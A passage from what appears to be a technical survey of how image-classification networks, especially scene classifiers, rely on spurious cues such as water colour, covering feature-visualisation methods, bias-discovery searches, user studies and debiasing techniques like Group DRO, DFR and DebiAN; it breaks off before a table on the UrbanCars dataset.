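Even a search that found the highest-scoring image would not show how much each cue matters. Suppose a network's "grotto" score is 3 times the visibility of a cave roof plus 0.1 times the blueness of the water, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest possible score, 3.1, requires a fully visible roof and the bluest possible water. The generated image would therefore have vivid blue water, although removing all the blue would lower the score by only 0.1.

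A cue can also raise the scores of several categories at once. Rock walls may raise the scores of both "swimming hole" and "grotto", and would then appear in both pictures without helping to tell them apart. When Nguyen and colleagues maximised the scores for Indian and African elephants, the two pictures were almost indistinguishable. In a preliminary trial they instead maximised the probability, which rises only when a category's score increases relative to the others. The two pictures then differed, although the patterns were hard to interpret. Maximising the probability would probably be better for swimming holes and grottos, because it favours cues that distinguish the two.

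### Dumbbells with arms, and DeepDream

The best-known example of an unwanted cue in a generated picture comes from *Inceptionism*, by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) at Google. They started from noise, required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, and generated pictures of several objects. The dumbbells came with muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggest that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The arm is a spurious cue because a dumbbell need not be held. *Inceptionism* reports no test on photographs of dumbbells alone, so it is unknown whether the network would have mislabelled them.

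Other pictures in the post come from a method now called DeepDream, in which nobody chooses a category. The user supplies a photograph and picks a layer, and the program changes the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer already detects. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the first steps make it look more like one, which activates the bird units more strongly, and after enough steps a detailed bird appears in the sky. Lower layers produce strokes and simple ornamental patterns, and higher layers produce whole objects.

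The code is in a notebook called *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*. The gradient it uses is the one for maximising

½ × [ a(1)² + a(2)² + … ]

where each a is the activity of one unit at one position. Raising an activity of 4 by 0.1 adds about 0.4 to this total, while raising an activity of 1 by 0.1 adds only about 0.1. The search therefore puts most of its effort into patterns that are already strong.

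The notebook scales each step so that the colour values change by an average of 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. It starts with ten steps on a copy shrunk to about 36% of the photograph's width, then repeatedly enlarges the result by a factor of 1.4 and takes ten more steps, using four sizes in all. Patterns added to the small copy become large shapes in the final picture, and the later steps add detail. A random shift of up to 32 pixels before each step keeps the patterns from forming a fixed grid.

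### Which network made which picture

*Inceptionism* is often the first thing people see about how image networks work inside, and its pictures of towers and pagodas look as if a scene network generated them. Mordvintsev and colleagues name the training data for only some of the pictures. Two weeks after *Inceptionism*, they released their code in a second post, *DeepDream* (2015), with one more example.

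| Picture | Network |
|---|---|
| Dumbbells with arms | One that they designed, training data not stated |
| Animals in clouds | One trained mostly on images of animals |
| Towers and pagodas on horizons, buildings in place of rocks and trees, birds and insects in leaves | Not stated |
| Pictures grown from noise | GoogLeNet trained on Places205 |
| Landscape in the second post | One trained on Places |
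| Cloudy sky in the notebook | GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet |

According to the notebook, many of the pictures in the original post came from the Places network, so it may well have generated the towers and pagodas. But a network trained on ImageNet could also have generated them, because ImageNet has categories for structures such as beacons and prisons. The birds and insects in the same set fit a network trained on animals better than one trained on places. These pictures are therefore weak evidence about scene networks.

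It is also unclear what the towers would mean if the Places network did make them. In photographs, towers often stand above a horizon, so a horizon may slightly activate a tower unit. Or the unit may respond to any upright edge above a level line. DeepDream would turn either response into a tower, even if the response was too weak to affect the network's label for the original photograph.

The contrast is clearest among pictures whose source network is named. The pictures that the Places network generated from noise are full of architectural shapes, while users of the ImageNet network that the notebook loads by default mostly got animals. *Deepdream prototypes* (2015), an artist's page about using the code, mentions "dog-fish", "camel-birds" and the famous "puppy slugs". The artist also found bowls shaped like chalices by choosing a lower layer, so the choice of layer can change the subject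 as well as the level of detail.

This is good evidence that training determines what a network can be made to draw, but the comparison is not controlled, because the published examples start from different images and may use different layers. The released code would allow a better comparison, since a user can swap one GoogLeNet for another and keep the same starting image, layer and settings. Even then, the two networks would differ in their labels as well as their training photographs. Labels matter because a network trained to distinguish many dog breeds needs many dog detectors, just as the objects most often detected in Zhou and colleagues' scene network were those that best separated its categories. Measuring the effect of water colour on the pictures would require comparing two networks trained on the same scene labels but with different mixes of blue and green water.

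Buildings are a legitimate cue for many kinds of place. The images generated from the Places network show that it learned to detect buildings, which naming its units had already established, and they give no sign that it relies on a shortcut.

### Letting a generator draw the picture

Most pictures generated with hand-designed penalties do not look like photographs. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the penalties with a generator, a second network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Their generator had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activities in one layer of CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet. To make its images more realistic, it was trained alongside another network that learned to distinguish them from real photographs.

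The search then adjusts the code y instead of the pixels. It looks for the code with the highest value of

h(G(y)) − λ × ‖y‖

where G(y) is the generator's image, h is the activity of the chosen unit or category in the network under study, and ‖y‖ is the length of the code. Nguyen and colleagues set λ to 0.005 and kept each number in the code within the range usual for real photographs. The gradient passes from the category score back through the image to the code, while both networks stay fixed.

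Nguyen and colleagues used this method on an AlexNet trained on Places205, which had a top-1 accuracy of 50.1%. They judged that the generator worked well for scene categories, although it had been trained only on ImageNet. The images it produced for the network's internal units also broadly matched the labels people had given those units based on photographs. In one case, the images added to the label by showing that a unit for television screens also responded to the people on the screen.

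Nguyen and colleagues argue that generated pictures can separate cues that always appear together in photographs. If a photograph of a lawn mower on grass activates the "lawn mower" unit, either the mower or the grass could be responsible. They say that if grass also appears in a picture generated from scratch to activate the unit, one can be more confident that the network uses grass.

This argument is weaker when a generator produces the picture, because the generator may have learned to put grass under mowers. Suppose that increasing one number in the code adds both a mower and grass. The mower raises the score by 2 and the grass lowers it by 0.5. The score still rises by 1.5, so the search increases the number, and the finished picture contains grass even though grass counts against the label. Similarly, a generator trained mostly on green forests may produce a green forest for a classifier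 that needs only tree trunks.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much their generator itself shapes the images it produces. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of those classes. They cut the copied images into quarters and rearranged them for the first network, switched the colour channels for the second, and blurred the images for the third. With the same generator, the pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, switched colours and washed-out detail, respectively.

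The generator can produce unnatural colours when a classifier responds more strongly to them. The test does not show where the colours come from when the classifier responds equally to all colours. Nobody seems to have investigated this by generating pictures for a scene network trained on greyscale photographs, with each picture converted to grey before the network receives it. Such a network cannot respond more strongly to green than to another colour of the same brightness, so if its forests were still green, the colour would come from the generator.

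Changing the classifier while keeping the generator the same helps separate their influences. Nguyen and colleagues did this with school buses, which their generated pictures seldom showed whole. Only 2% of the training photographs showed a bus in a standard view. When the researchers moved such photographs into a separate class and trained a new classifier, the generated pictures for that class showed entire buses with wheels and windows, a change that must have come from the classifier.

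They also generated pictures at intervals during the training of one ImageNet network. Early on, the picture for "swimming trunks" showed people against a blue ocean. At around 300,000 training steps, it gradually changed to show the clothing itself. This fits the idea that networks learn readily available cues first, and suggests that further training can make such a cue less prominent. But this is only one class, and the network may have kept using the ocean after it stopped appearing in the picture.

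There is less reason to trust the method on newer network designs. The pictures were best when the network under study had the same design as the one used to train the generator. They tended to get worse as the designs became less similar, and ResNet was less similar than GoogLeNet. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the search settings that gave the best-looking pictures, but they found no correlation between how recognisable a picture was and how strongly it activated the unit, so a convincing picture is not necessarily a better guide to the network than an ugly one.

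### Looking for the change that matters most

In *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, Li and Xu (2021) looked for a gradual change to an image that has a large effect on a classifier, rather than generating one ideal picture. They used StyleGAN generators, each trained on a single LSUN category, such as bedrooms, so that all of a generator's images should show that category. Moving a generator's input code in one direction might add windows, and moving it in another might change the light.

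Their method starts with a random code and a random direction. It generates six images at equal steps along the direction and records the probability p that the classifier gives to the correct label for each. It then calculates

average change = ( |p2 − p1| + |p3 − p2| + … + |p6 − p5| ) / 5

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average change is 0.7/5, or 0.14. The program adjusts the direction 1,000 times to make this average as large as possible. People then look at the images along the final direction and name what changes.

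For a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, Li and Xu report these results:

| Category | What changed along the direction |
|---|---|
| Tower | Whether it looks like the Eiffel Tower |
| Bedroom | Number of beds |
| Conference room | Layout |
| Bridge | Buildings in the background |

The Eiffel Tower result looks most like a shortcut, because a tower doesn't have to resemble the Eiffel Tower. The buildings behind a bridge are also a spurious cue by the working test. The number of beds is less clear. Places has a separate category for hotel rooms, which often have two beds, and some of the generated rooms may belong in that category. The layout of a conference room may be part of what defines a conference room.

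None of the four attributes is a colour or a texture, although the search could have found either. For cats, which Li and Xu tested with an ImageNet classifier, it did find the shade of the fur. But with only four scene categories and one reported direction for each, we can't conclude that objects and layout matter more to scene networks than colour. A direction can also change several things at once. As a tower becomes more like the Eiffel Tower, its colour, its ironwork and the sky around it may all change, and people will probably name the landmark. Li and Xu asked ten people to name the most obvious change in such images, and their most common answers matched the attributes reported for towers, bedrooms and conference rooms. This shows that people could see those changes, but other changes in the images may also have affected the score.

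Li and Xu got mixed results when they tested the search on classifiers with a known bias. They trained these classifiers on two collections of simple images with a planted association, then compared the direction the search found with the true one. The average match was 0.23 on one collection and 0.17 on the other, where 1 is perfect. Each code had ten numbers, and a random direction would average about 0.26, so by this measure the search did no better than chance. It did avoid rediscovering the correct label, with the help of a penalty that was unnecessary in the scene tests. On two sets of face classifiers, where codes had 512 numbers and chance is about 0.04, it scored 0.06 and 0.17. The true direction was less certain there, because Li and Xu chose it from four candidate attributes according to which affected the classifier most.

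Li and Xu acknowledge that the generator's training data limits what the search can find. If LSUN had no towers in fog, no direction would reveal a network's dependence on clear skies. LSUN also kept duplicate images, so a landmark that appears on many websites may have made up a large part of its tower collection. The generator could then have learned the Eiffel Tower especially well, which would make the Eiffel Tower direction easy to find. A generator trained on different photographs might give a different result for the same classifier.

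### Searching with words

All the methods so far need gradients from inside the network. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the probabilities a classifier returns, so it could work on a commercial service that keeps its network private. The method first gives the prompt "a picture of a random object" to FLUX.1-schnell, a program that makes images from text. The classifier then returns the probability that the image belongs to the chosen class. A simple rule compares this probability with a running average of earlier ones and turns the result into a written instruction, such as to keep making small changes or to try a different subject. One copy of a language model suggests how to improve the prompt, and another rewrites it.

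The cycle repeats up to 1,000 times. As it runs, the program takes words from the successful prompts, generates an image from each word alone, and keeps the five words whose images give the class the highest probability. In an ImageNet ResNet-50, the "snorkel" class responded more to water, waves and sea animals than to the snorkel itself. This agrees with Wong and colleagues' finding that added water could produce the label "snorkel".

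Carnemolla and colleagues tested UNBOX on 30 ImageNet classes, a collection of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and a collection of celebrity faces, but not on a scene dataset. The closest case to a scene category is the ImageNet class "library", which a vision transformer often assigned to classrooms and notice boards. On the bird collection, with the starting prompt "a picture of a bird", the method identified two cues that were already known, branches for landbirds and water for waterbirds.

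Across the 30 classes, the similarity between the five words and the class name was 0.64 for the ResNet-50 and 0.49 for the transformer, compared with 0.03 for random words. CLIP-Dissect, which needs the network's weights and a set of photographs, scored 0.77 and 0.27 respectively. These figures are weak evidence of how well UNBOX finds spurious cues. Carnemolla and colleagues point out that a low similarity may mean that the classifier relies on something other than the named object, but it may equally mean that the search failed.

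The method is weakest on colour and texture. Carnemolla and colleagues report that it works poorly for classes that depend on textures or fine colour patterns, because these are hard to describe in words. For "howler monkey", whose photographs often have dense foliage in the background, the search kept fluctuating and converged poorly. "Green water" is easy to write in a prompt, but the image program will probably add rocks and trees, and it may make the water of a "grotto" blue even if the prompt doesn't mention the colour. Testing single words doesn't remove this problem, because even a one-word prompt produces a complete picture.

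Generating images for many scenes would also be slow. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so the full 1,000 steps for one scene take just over four hours. Covering all 365 Places categories could take up to 63 days, although the search stops early if ten images in a row get the right label.

### What people learn from the pictures

Generated images are useful only if they help people predict how a network will respond to photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using units from a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. Participants saw images that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. In the first experiment, ten people were right 82% of the time after seeing generated images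 and 92% after seeing real photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster after seeing photographs.

A second experiment with 23 people gave a larger gap, 72% against 91%. When shown only one strongly activating image, people scored about 65% if it was generated and 73% if it was real. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference, and neither did choosing units that other researchers had picked as easy to interpret.

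Real examples arguably have an unfair advantage because the test images are also real. Borowski and colleagues respond that people want explanations of how a network treats real images. That is a good answer for predicting a unit's activity, but it is less convincing for finding spurious cues. Suppose a unit responds to green water, and all the example photographs show green water surrounded by trees. Someone who wrongly thinks the unit detects trees will still choose the right photograph, and so score well, as long as trees and green water appear together. A better test for spurious cues would pair a photograph of blue water among trees with one of green water among bare rocks.

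People could probably not do much better than 82% with these pictures, because Borowski and colleagues chose test photographs from the extremes of each unit's activity to make the task as easy as possible. They tested only one visualisation method and no scene network.

### Whether the network treats the pictures like photographs

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its generated pictures misleading. They added a small group of units that detects whether the input is a photograph or a generated image. In one example, the altered output still responds to feathers in photographs, but it switches to a doughnut unit when the input is a generated image, so activation maximisation produces a picture of a doughnut. Altering every output of a GoogLeNet in this way lowered its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet only from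 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second technique, which needs no detector, they made activation maximisation produce nearly the same picture for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 without changing the network's accuracy.

Few people would tamper with a scene network in this way, but the trick depends on a difference between photographs and generated images that could also matter in ordinary networks. Geirhos and colleagues therefore compared how an unaltered GoogLeNet processes the two. For each layer, they measured how similar the pattern of activity was for a generated picture of a class and photographs of that class, and put the result on a scale:

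similarity = (S_generated − S_different) / (S_same − S_different)

Here S_generated is the similarity between the generated picture and the photographs, S_same is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and S_different is that between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that the network processes the picture like another photograph of the class, and 0 means like a photograph of a different class.

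The scores were near 0 for about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the activations for a generated cat resembled those for a real cat no more than the activations for a photograph of a pizza did. Geirhos and colleagues would accept a difference in the earliest layers, because a picture of a proper cat may contain unusual edges and textures, but the mismatch continued into layers that respond to parts of objects. The early mismatch also means that a generated picture can reach a high category score with colours and textures quite unlike those in the photographs.

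Geirhos and colleagues ran this check on one network and one visualisation method, and they recommend that anyone who proposes a new method run it too. Images from a generator look more like photographs and might do better, but looking natural would not be enough to pass the check, and passing would not prove a method reliable.

They also proved a more general limit. A perfect activation-maximisation picture shows where a unit's activity is highest, and a matching picture can show where it is lowest. Without strong further knowledge of the network, these two pictures cannot guarantee a correct prediction of the unit's activity for any other image, or even show whether it will be closer to the highest or the lowest. Suppose a swimming-hole score is highest for pure green water and lowest for pure blue. It might fall steadily between the two, or stay high until the water is almost entirely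 blue. The two pictures would be the same in both cases, but turquoise water would lower the score noticeably only in the first.

The proof rules out a guarantee but does not show that the pictures are useless. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' study did much better than chance with them, at least on extreme cases. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that real examples can be manipulated too, citing later work that altered which photographs activate a unit most. They advise using generated pictures to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis, and always looking at real photographs as well.

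### From a generated picture to photographs

Suppose a generated picture of a swimming hole has green water. A researcher could first look at the photographs that the network scores highest for that category. If their water is also green, the generator is less likely to have introduced the colour, but the network may still be responding to something else in the photographs. The researcher could then recolour the water in photographs of swimming holes, make a control change for comparison, and count how often the label changes.

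If the generated picture has blue water, the researcher should still run the recolouring test, because the network may score many other images just as highly. For a category that includes both forest pools and desert pools, the picture may show only one kind, or a blend of the two, even if the network relies on a different colour for each.

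## Retraining so that the network relies less on a cue

If a recolouring test shows that a network relies on the colour of water, researchers can retrain it in a way that makes the colour less useful. If they have a record of the water colour in every photograph, they can change the mix of photographs or give some of them more weight. Without such a record, random colour changes during training may help. If nobody knows what the cue is, researchers can use a program to try to infer it from the network's mistakes. These methods have been tested mostly on birds, faces, cars and digits, and only one study seems to have tested any of them on ordinary scene photographs.

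### When every photograph has a record of the cue

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) defines a group as all the photographs that share both a label and a value of the cue. The invented collection has four groups: 800 swimming holes with non-blue water, 200 with blue water, 150 grottos with non-blue water and 850 with blue water. In a bias-conflicting image, such as a blue swimming hole or a non-blue grotto, the cue points to the wrong label. The other images are bias-aligned. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group. The rule that uses only water colour has an average accuracy of 82.5% but a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

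One remedy is to keep only 150 photographs from each group. Colour then carries no information about the label, but 1,400 of the 2,000 photographs go unused. Another is to keep all the photographs and draw from each group equally often, so that each non-blue grotto comes up about five times as often as each non-blue swimming hole. Multiplying the loss on photographs from the rarer groups has the same effect on average. Balancing the labels alone would change nothing, because the collection already has 1,000 photographs of each kind.

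A stricter method, Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), changes what training tries to minimise. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, write the objective as

worst-group loss = max over g of R(g)

where R(g) is the average loss on group g. Suppose a network could use only one of two rules. The colour rule has an average loss of 0.67 bits, but 2.66 bits on non-blue grottos, because it gives their correct label a probability of only 0.16. The other rule uses the rocks, not very well, and gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 in every photograph, for a loss of 0.74 bits in every group. Ordinary training would favour the colour rule, while Group DRO would favour the rocks.

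Places has no record of water colour, although a program that outlines water could provide an estimate. The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of cues. Ten cues that are each present or absent would divide 365 categories into 365 × 1,024 = 373,760 groups. The standard training set has about 1.8 million photographs, an average of about five per group, and many groups would be empty.

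If people outline the cue in each picture, training can instead penalise the network for relying on the outlined region. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes a flaw in this method, using medical images in which coloured patches were correlated with harmless cases. After training with the penalty, the network did well on images without the bias, but it still treated the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. Extending the penalty to evidence against the other diagnosis removed the problem. Scene networks could have the same flaw, since a network can use the absence of blue water as evidence for "swimming hole".

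### Birds on Places backgrounds

Much of the research on group methods uses Waterbirds, a benchmark made by pasting birds cut from photographs onto land and water backgrounds from Places. The network has to classify each bird as a landbird or a waterbird. In the training set, about 95% of the birds appear on the expected background.

Waterbirds tests whether a network can ignore the place shown in an image, so a network that could not tell a lake from a forest might still get a perfect score. The bird and its background also occupy different pixels, whereas in a photograph of a swimming hole, the same pixels show both the water, which is a proper cue, and its green colour, which is not.

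Group methods work well on this benchmark. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. Group DRO raises the worst-group accuracy to 91.4% but lowers the average to 93.5%.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) does slightly better, with 92.9% accuracy on the worst group and 94.2% on average, and takes much less computation. It trains the network as usual, freezes everything except the last layer, and fits a new last layer on a small set of other photographs with equal numbers from each group. Only the photographs in this small set have to be labelled with the cue.

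Other researchers had found that refitting the last layer helps even when the new photographs are as unbalanced as the old ones. Hill and colleagues first suspected that ordinary training squeezes the features of each class together, mostly around the larger groups, and that new photographs undo this. Their experiments did not support the idea. Refitting brought no improvement when the new photographs had the same mix of groups as the training set, but worst-group accuracy rose sharply when the mix was more even. The earlier gains came mainly from procedures that evened out the groups as a side effect.

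For scenes, this would therefore require a fairly small number of images of blue swimming holes and non-blue grottos. The frozen features would also have to contain the proper cue. If a network has one unit for non-blue water and another for blue water, a new last layer can give both a positive weight for "swimming hole". If it has only the unit for non-blue water, the new layer cannot directly recognise a blue pool by its water.

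Wang, Li and colleagues save several versions of a network during training, refit the last layer of each on balanced photographs, and then choose between them, because the best version before refitting may not be the best afterwards. They also change the training before refitting. They measure each picture's margin, which is how much closer its features are to the average of its own class than to that of the nearest other class, and split the pictures at the median. The half with the smaller margins should contain more bias-conflicting pictures. They then train the network to use evidence that works in both halves. Together, these steps raised average worst-group accuracy on standard benchmarks from 83.9%, the best earlier result with the same access to group labels, to 87.0%.

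### Random colours and painted surfaces

If the cue is known but nobody has recorded it, training can vary it at random. Colour jitter slightly changes the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of each photograph every time the network receives it. If the hue could take any value, the network could no longer use the colour of the water to predict the label.

In practice the changes are much smaller. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that jitter with an intensity of 0.1, applied half the time, raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy by 0.1% but made it confuse some pairs of classes more often. Stronger or more frequent jitter lowered the average. In the usual software, an intensity of 0.1 shifts the hue by up to 36 degrees on the colour circle. Pure green and pure blue are 120 degrees apart, so jitter this mild would leave most green pools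 green.

Enough colour jitter, meaning random changes to the colours of training images, reduces a network's reliance on colour. In *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023), it made an ordinary network about as robust to changes of hue as a network that received only greyscale images. Reducing this reliance is a problem wherever colour is good evidence. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) studied networks that learn without labels, by giving similar features to altered copies of the same image. On a dataset of flowers, the features gave 30.0% accuracy with the standard colour changes, which include conversion to grey, and 42.8% with changes that imitate different kinds of natural light. But on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images of 100 kinds of object, the standard changes did better, with 59.9% against 47.3%.

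An ordinary test can fail to show that a network has lost its ability to use colour. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) describes a robot-control model trained on images with varied lighting colours. It succeeded at about 90% of one set of tasks whether its camera images were in colour or grey, because the tasks rarely required it to use colour to tell apart objects of the same shape. A scene network could likewise keep its average accuracy on Places while getting worse at the few categories that need colour.

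*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) suggests adding grey copies, or extra photographs in other colours, only for the classes that lose accuracy in greyscale. The network would still need colour to recognise green snakes. However, if only swimming holes and forests had grey copies, greyness itself could become a cue for those labels.

Restyling changes surface texture as well as colour. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) describes two versions, one that replaces every training picture with a copy in the style of a random painting and one that adds the copies to the originals. The effect of restyling on a network's preference for shape over texture is well documented for objects, although Burgert and colleagues dispute how strong the preference for texture was originally.

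A gentler method smooths away fine texture and keeps strong edges. In *Learning Visual Representations for Transfer Learning by Suppressing Texture*, Mishra, Shah and colleagues (2020) added such images to the training set and found better results on eight datasets. One of the largest gains was on a dataset of textures, so the network could evidently still use texture.

There is hardly any evidence on whether such retraining works for scene networks. Even *NeuroView*, which added restyled copies to Places photographs, did not test whether its network relied less on colour or texture. No published study seems to have trained a scene network with strong colour jitter and then tested it on recoloured photographs. Restyling would also erase some valid cues, such as the look of snow on a ski slope.

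### Inferring the groups from mistakes

A network that relies on a spurious cue should make most of its mistakes on bias-conflicting images. Just Train Twice (JTT) therefore trains one network briefly, then trains a second with more weight on the images the first got wrong.

In the invented collection, a first network that used only colour would misclassify exactly the 350 bias-conflicting photographs. If each of these counted five times in retraining, there would be 800 swimming holes and 750 grottos among the non-blue photographs, and 1,000 swimming holes and 850 grottos among the blue ones, so colour would be almost useless for telling the two apart. But if each counted ten times, there would be 800 non-blue swimming holes and 1,500 non-blue grottos, and the network could learn the opposite rule. Choosing the right weight usually requires some photographs labelled for the cue, which is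 why JTT needs group labels for its validation set.

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) refits only the last layer, weighting each photograph in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network assigned to the correct label. The weight falls smoothly as p rises, with no sharp division between right and wrong answers. With γ = 5, a photograph with p = 0.1 counts about 55 times as much as one with p = 0.9. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) uses a network's errors to find patterns in its features that lead to wrong labels, then also refits only the last layer.

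Real networks also misclassify photographs for reasons unrelated to the cue. A dark photograph, a wrong label or an unusual scene, such as a campsite in a junkyard, produces a large loss regardless of the cue. This matters more for classifying scenes than for classifying birds, because a scene network that is right 55% of the time makes many mistakes, and only some of them involve a particular cue.

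### How DebiAN splits a category

In *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022) tried to separate the effect of a cue from general difficulty by training a second network to look for a visible difference. Their method, DebiAN, uses a classifier that labels the scene and a discoverer that divides the photographs of each category into two groups. The two networks have the same design but share no weights.

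Take n photographs with the same correct label. For photograph i, let p(i) be the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and q(i) the probability that the discoverer gives to group 1. The classifier's average confidence in each group is

P1 = Σ q(i) p(i) / Σ q(i)

P0 = Σ (1 − q(i)) p(i) / Σ (1 − q(i))

The discoverer minimises

−log |P1 − P0| − log( 1 − |Σ q(i) − Σ (1 − q(i))| / n )

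The first term is small when the classifier is much more confident in one group than in the other. The second term becomes very large when one group is nearly empty. Without it, the discoverer could put every photograph in group 1, which would leave P0 at zero and make the difference look large.

The classifier then minimises

−(1/n) × Σ (1 + W(i)) × log p(i)

where W(i) is the probability that photograph i belongs to the group with lower confidence. The program updates the classifier on one batch of photographs and the discoverer on the next, so the groups can change as the classifier learns.

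Here is an example with four bedrooms:

| Bedroom | Classifier's confidence p | Probability of group 1, q | Weight 1 + W |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The average confidence is 0.78 in group 1 and 0.42 in group 0, a difference of 0.36. With natural logarithms, the first term of the discoverer's loss is 1.02, and the second is zero because the groups are equally large. Group 0 has the lower confidence, so C and D get the larger weights. Putting A and B entirely in one group and C and D entirely in the other would raise the difference to 0.5 and lower the loss to 0.69.

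Li, Hoogs and Xu acknowledge that the balance term has a drawback, because real groups are often unequal. Splitting the invented swimming holes correctly into 800 and 200 would add 0.92 to the loss, so training may push the discoverer towards a more even split that does not match the cue. In tests on faces and digits, though, the method did better with the term than without it.

No weight can exceed 2, which limits how far the method can correct a strong association. Even if every bias-conflicting photograph in the invented collection counted twice, the colour rule would still be right for 1,650 of 2,350 weighted photographs, or 70%.

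### Ten scene categories

To test DebiAN on scenes, Li, Hoogs and Xu trained ResNet-18s on ten Places categories and tested them on the same categories in LSUN. They compared it with three other methods that need no record of the cue. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains one network to concentrate on easy photographs, and trains a second with more weight on photographs that are hard for the first. EIIL looks for two groups of photographs on which a briefly trained classifier behaves differently, then trains a new classifier to use evidence that works in both groups. PGI looks for groups similarly, but then penalises differences in the classifier's predictions between groups. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over three runs.

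| Method | Accuracy on LSUN (%) |
|---|---|
| DebiAN | 80.0 ± 0.4 |
| EIIL | 79.4 ± 0.2 |
| Ordinary training | 79.3 ± 0.3 |
| PGI | 74.1 ± 1.9 |
| LfF | 71.1 ± 1.0 |

DebiAN improves on ordinary training by 0.7 points. With three runs each and this much variation, two equally good methods would differ by that much about 7% of the time. The improvement may be real, but it is too small to matter much in practice.

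LSUN is also a lenient test because its photographs came from web searches similar to those used for the training set. A network that stopped using a spurious cue found in both collections would score no higher on LSUN. DebiAN might therefore have reduced reliance on some cues without raising average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy could show whether it did, but nobody had labelled the photographs by cue.

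Li, Hoogs and Xu also ran the discoverer on an ordinary scene classifier and used heat maps to work out what separated its groups:

| Category | Where the classifier did worse | Where it did better |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | Twin-size beds | Larger beds |
| Restaurant | Outdoors | Indoors |
| Bridge | Taken from on the bridge | Taken from elsewhere, often with mountains or water |
| Conference room | Many tables, chairs in view | One table as the main object |

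None of these is a colour or a texture. Li and Xu's earlier search with image generators pointed to similar attributes in three of these categories. The newer method needs no generator, so the overlap makes it more likely that beds, layout and background affect scene classifiers. But people named the groups by looking at examples, without counting how many photographs fitted the description.

A classifier may be less confident on one group of photographs because they are hard to identify, rather than because it relies on a spurious cue. For example, a photograph taken from the deck of a bridge shows a road with railings, which people also find hard to identify as a bridge. Giving such photographs more weight during retraining may be useful, but it would not necessarily remove a spurious cue.

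### Why two methods did harm

PGI lost 5 points and LfF lost 8. Li, Hoogs and Xu did not investigate why the methods lost points on scenes, but their experiments with digits suggest some reasons.

One experiment used handwritten digits on backgrounds with one colour on the left and another on the right. In training, each digit had its usual left colour 99% of the time and its usual right colour 95% of the time. In the test images, all four combinations of usual and unusual left and right colours were equally common. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would be 10% accurate.

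| Left colour | Right colour | Ordinary | LfF | EIIL | PGI | DebiAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 100.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
| Usual | Unusual | 97.1 | 4.7 | 97.2 | 82.6 | 95.6 |
| Unusual | Usual | 27.5 | 98.6 | 70.8 | 26.6 | 76.5 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.2 | 5.1 | 10.9 | 9.5 | 16.0 |
| Average | | 57.4 | 52.0 | 69.7 | 54.3 | 72.0 |

The ordinary network relied mainly on the left colour, whereas the network trained with LfF relied almost entirely on the right colour. Of the two cues, LfF's first network had learned only the left colour, which was the easier one. LfF therefore gave more weight to photographs with an unusual left colour, most of which still had the usual right colour.

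On digits with only one colour cue, LfF often did better than the other methods on bias-conflicting images and much worse on bias-aligned ones. Something similar may have happened with scenes. The photographs that are hard for LfF's first network would include unusual and mislabelled ones, and a classifier that concentrates on them could get worse at recognising ordinary bedrooms and kitchens.

PGI's trouble may come more from its penalty, or the penalty's strength, than from how it assigns groups. The small network that assigns them identified the left and right colours with 50.6% and 49.9% accuracy, which is about chance, and forcing predictions to match across meaningless groups can only hurt. But EIIL searches for groups by maximising the same quantity, and it did no harm on scenes. Li, Hoogs and Xu suspect that PGI is very sensitive to its settings, since it was among the best methods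 when the digits were coloured and among the worst when the background was.

DebiAN has the best average, but it reaches only 16.0% when both colours are unusual. A network that had learned the shapes of the digits would do equally well in all four rows.

### When removing one cue strengthens another

Photographs of scenes contain many cues at once, so the problem with the second colour could be common. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) examines it with UrbanCars, a dataset in which each picture is a Places photograph with a car and a second object pasted onto it. The network has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of city cars appear in a city setting, such as an alley, and 95% are next to a city object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear in country settings, such as forest roads, and next to country objects,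 such as cows, in the same proportions. Both cues are unusual for the type of car in only 0.25% of the training pictures.

The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls below the accuracy on the training mix when one or both cues are unusual.
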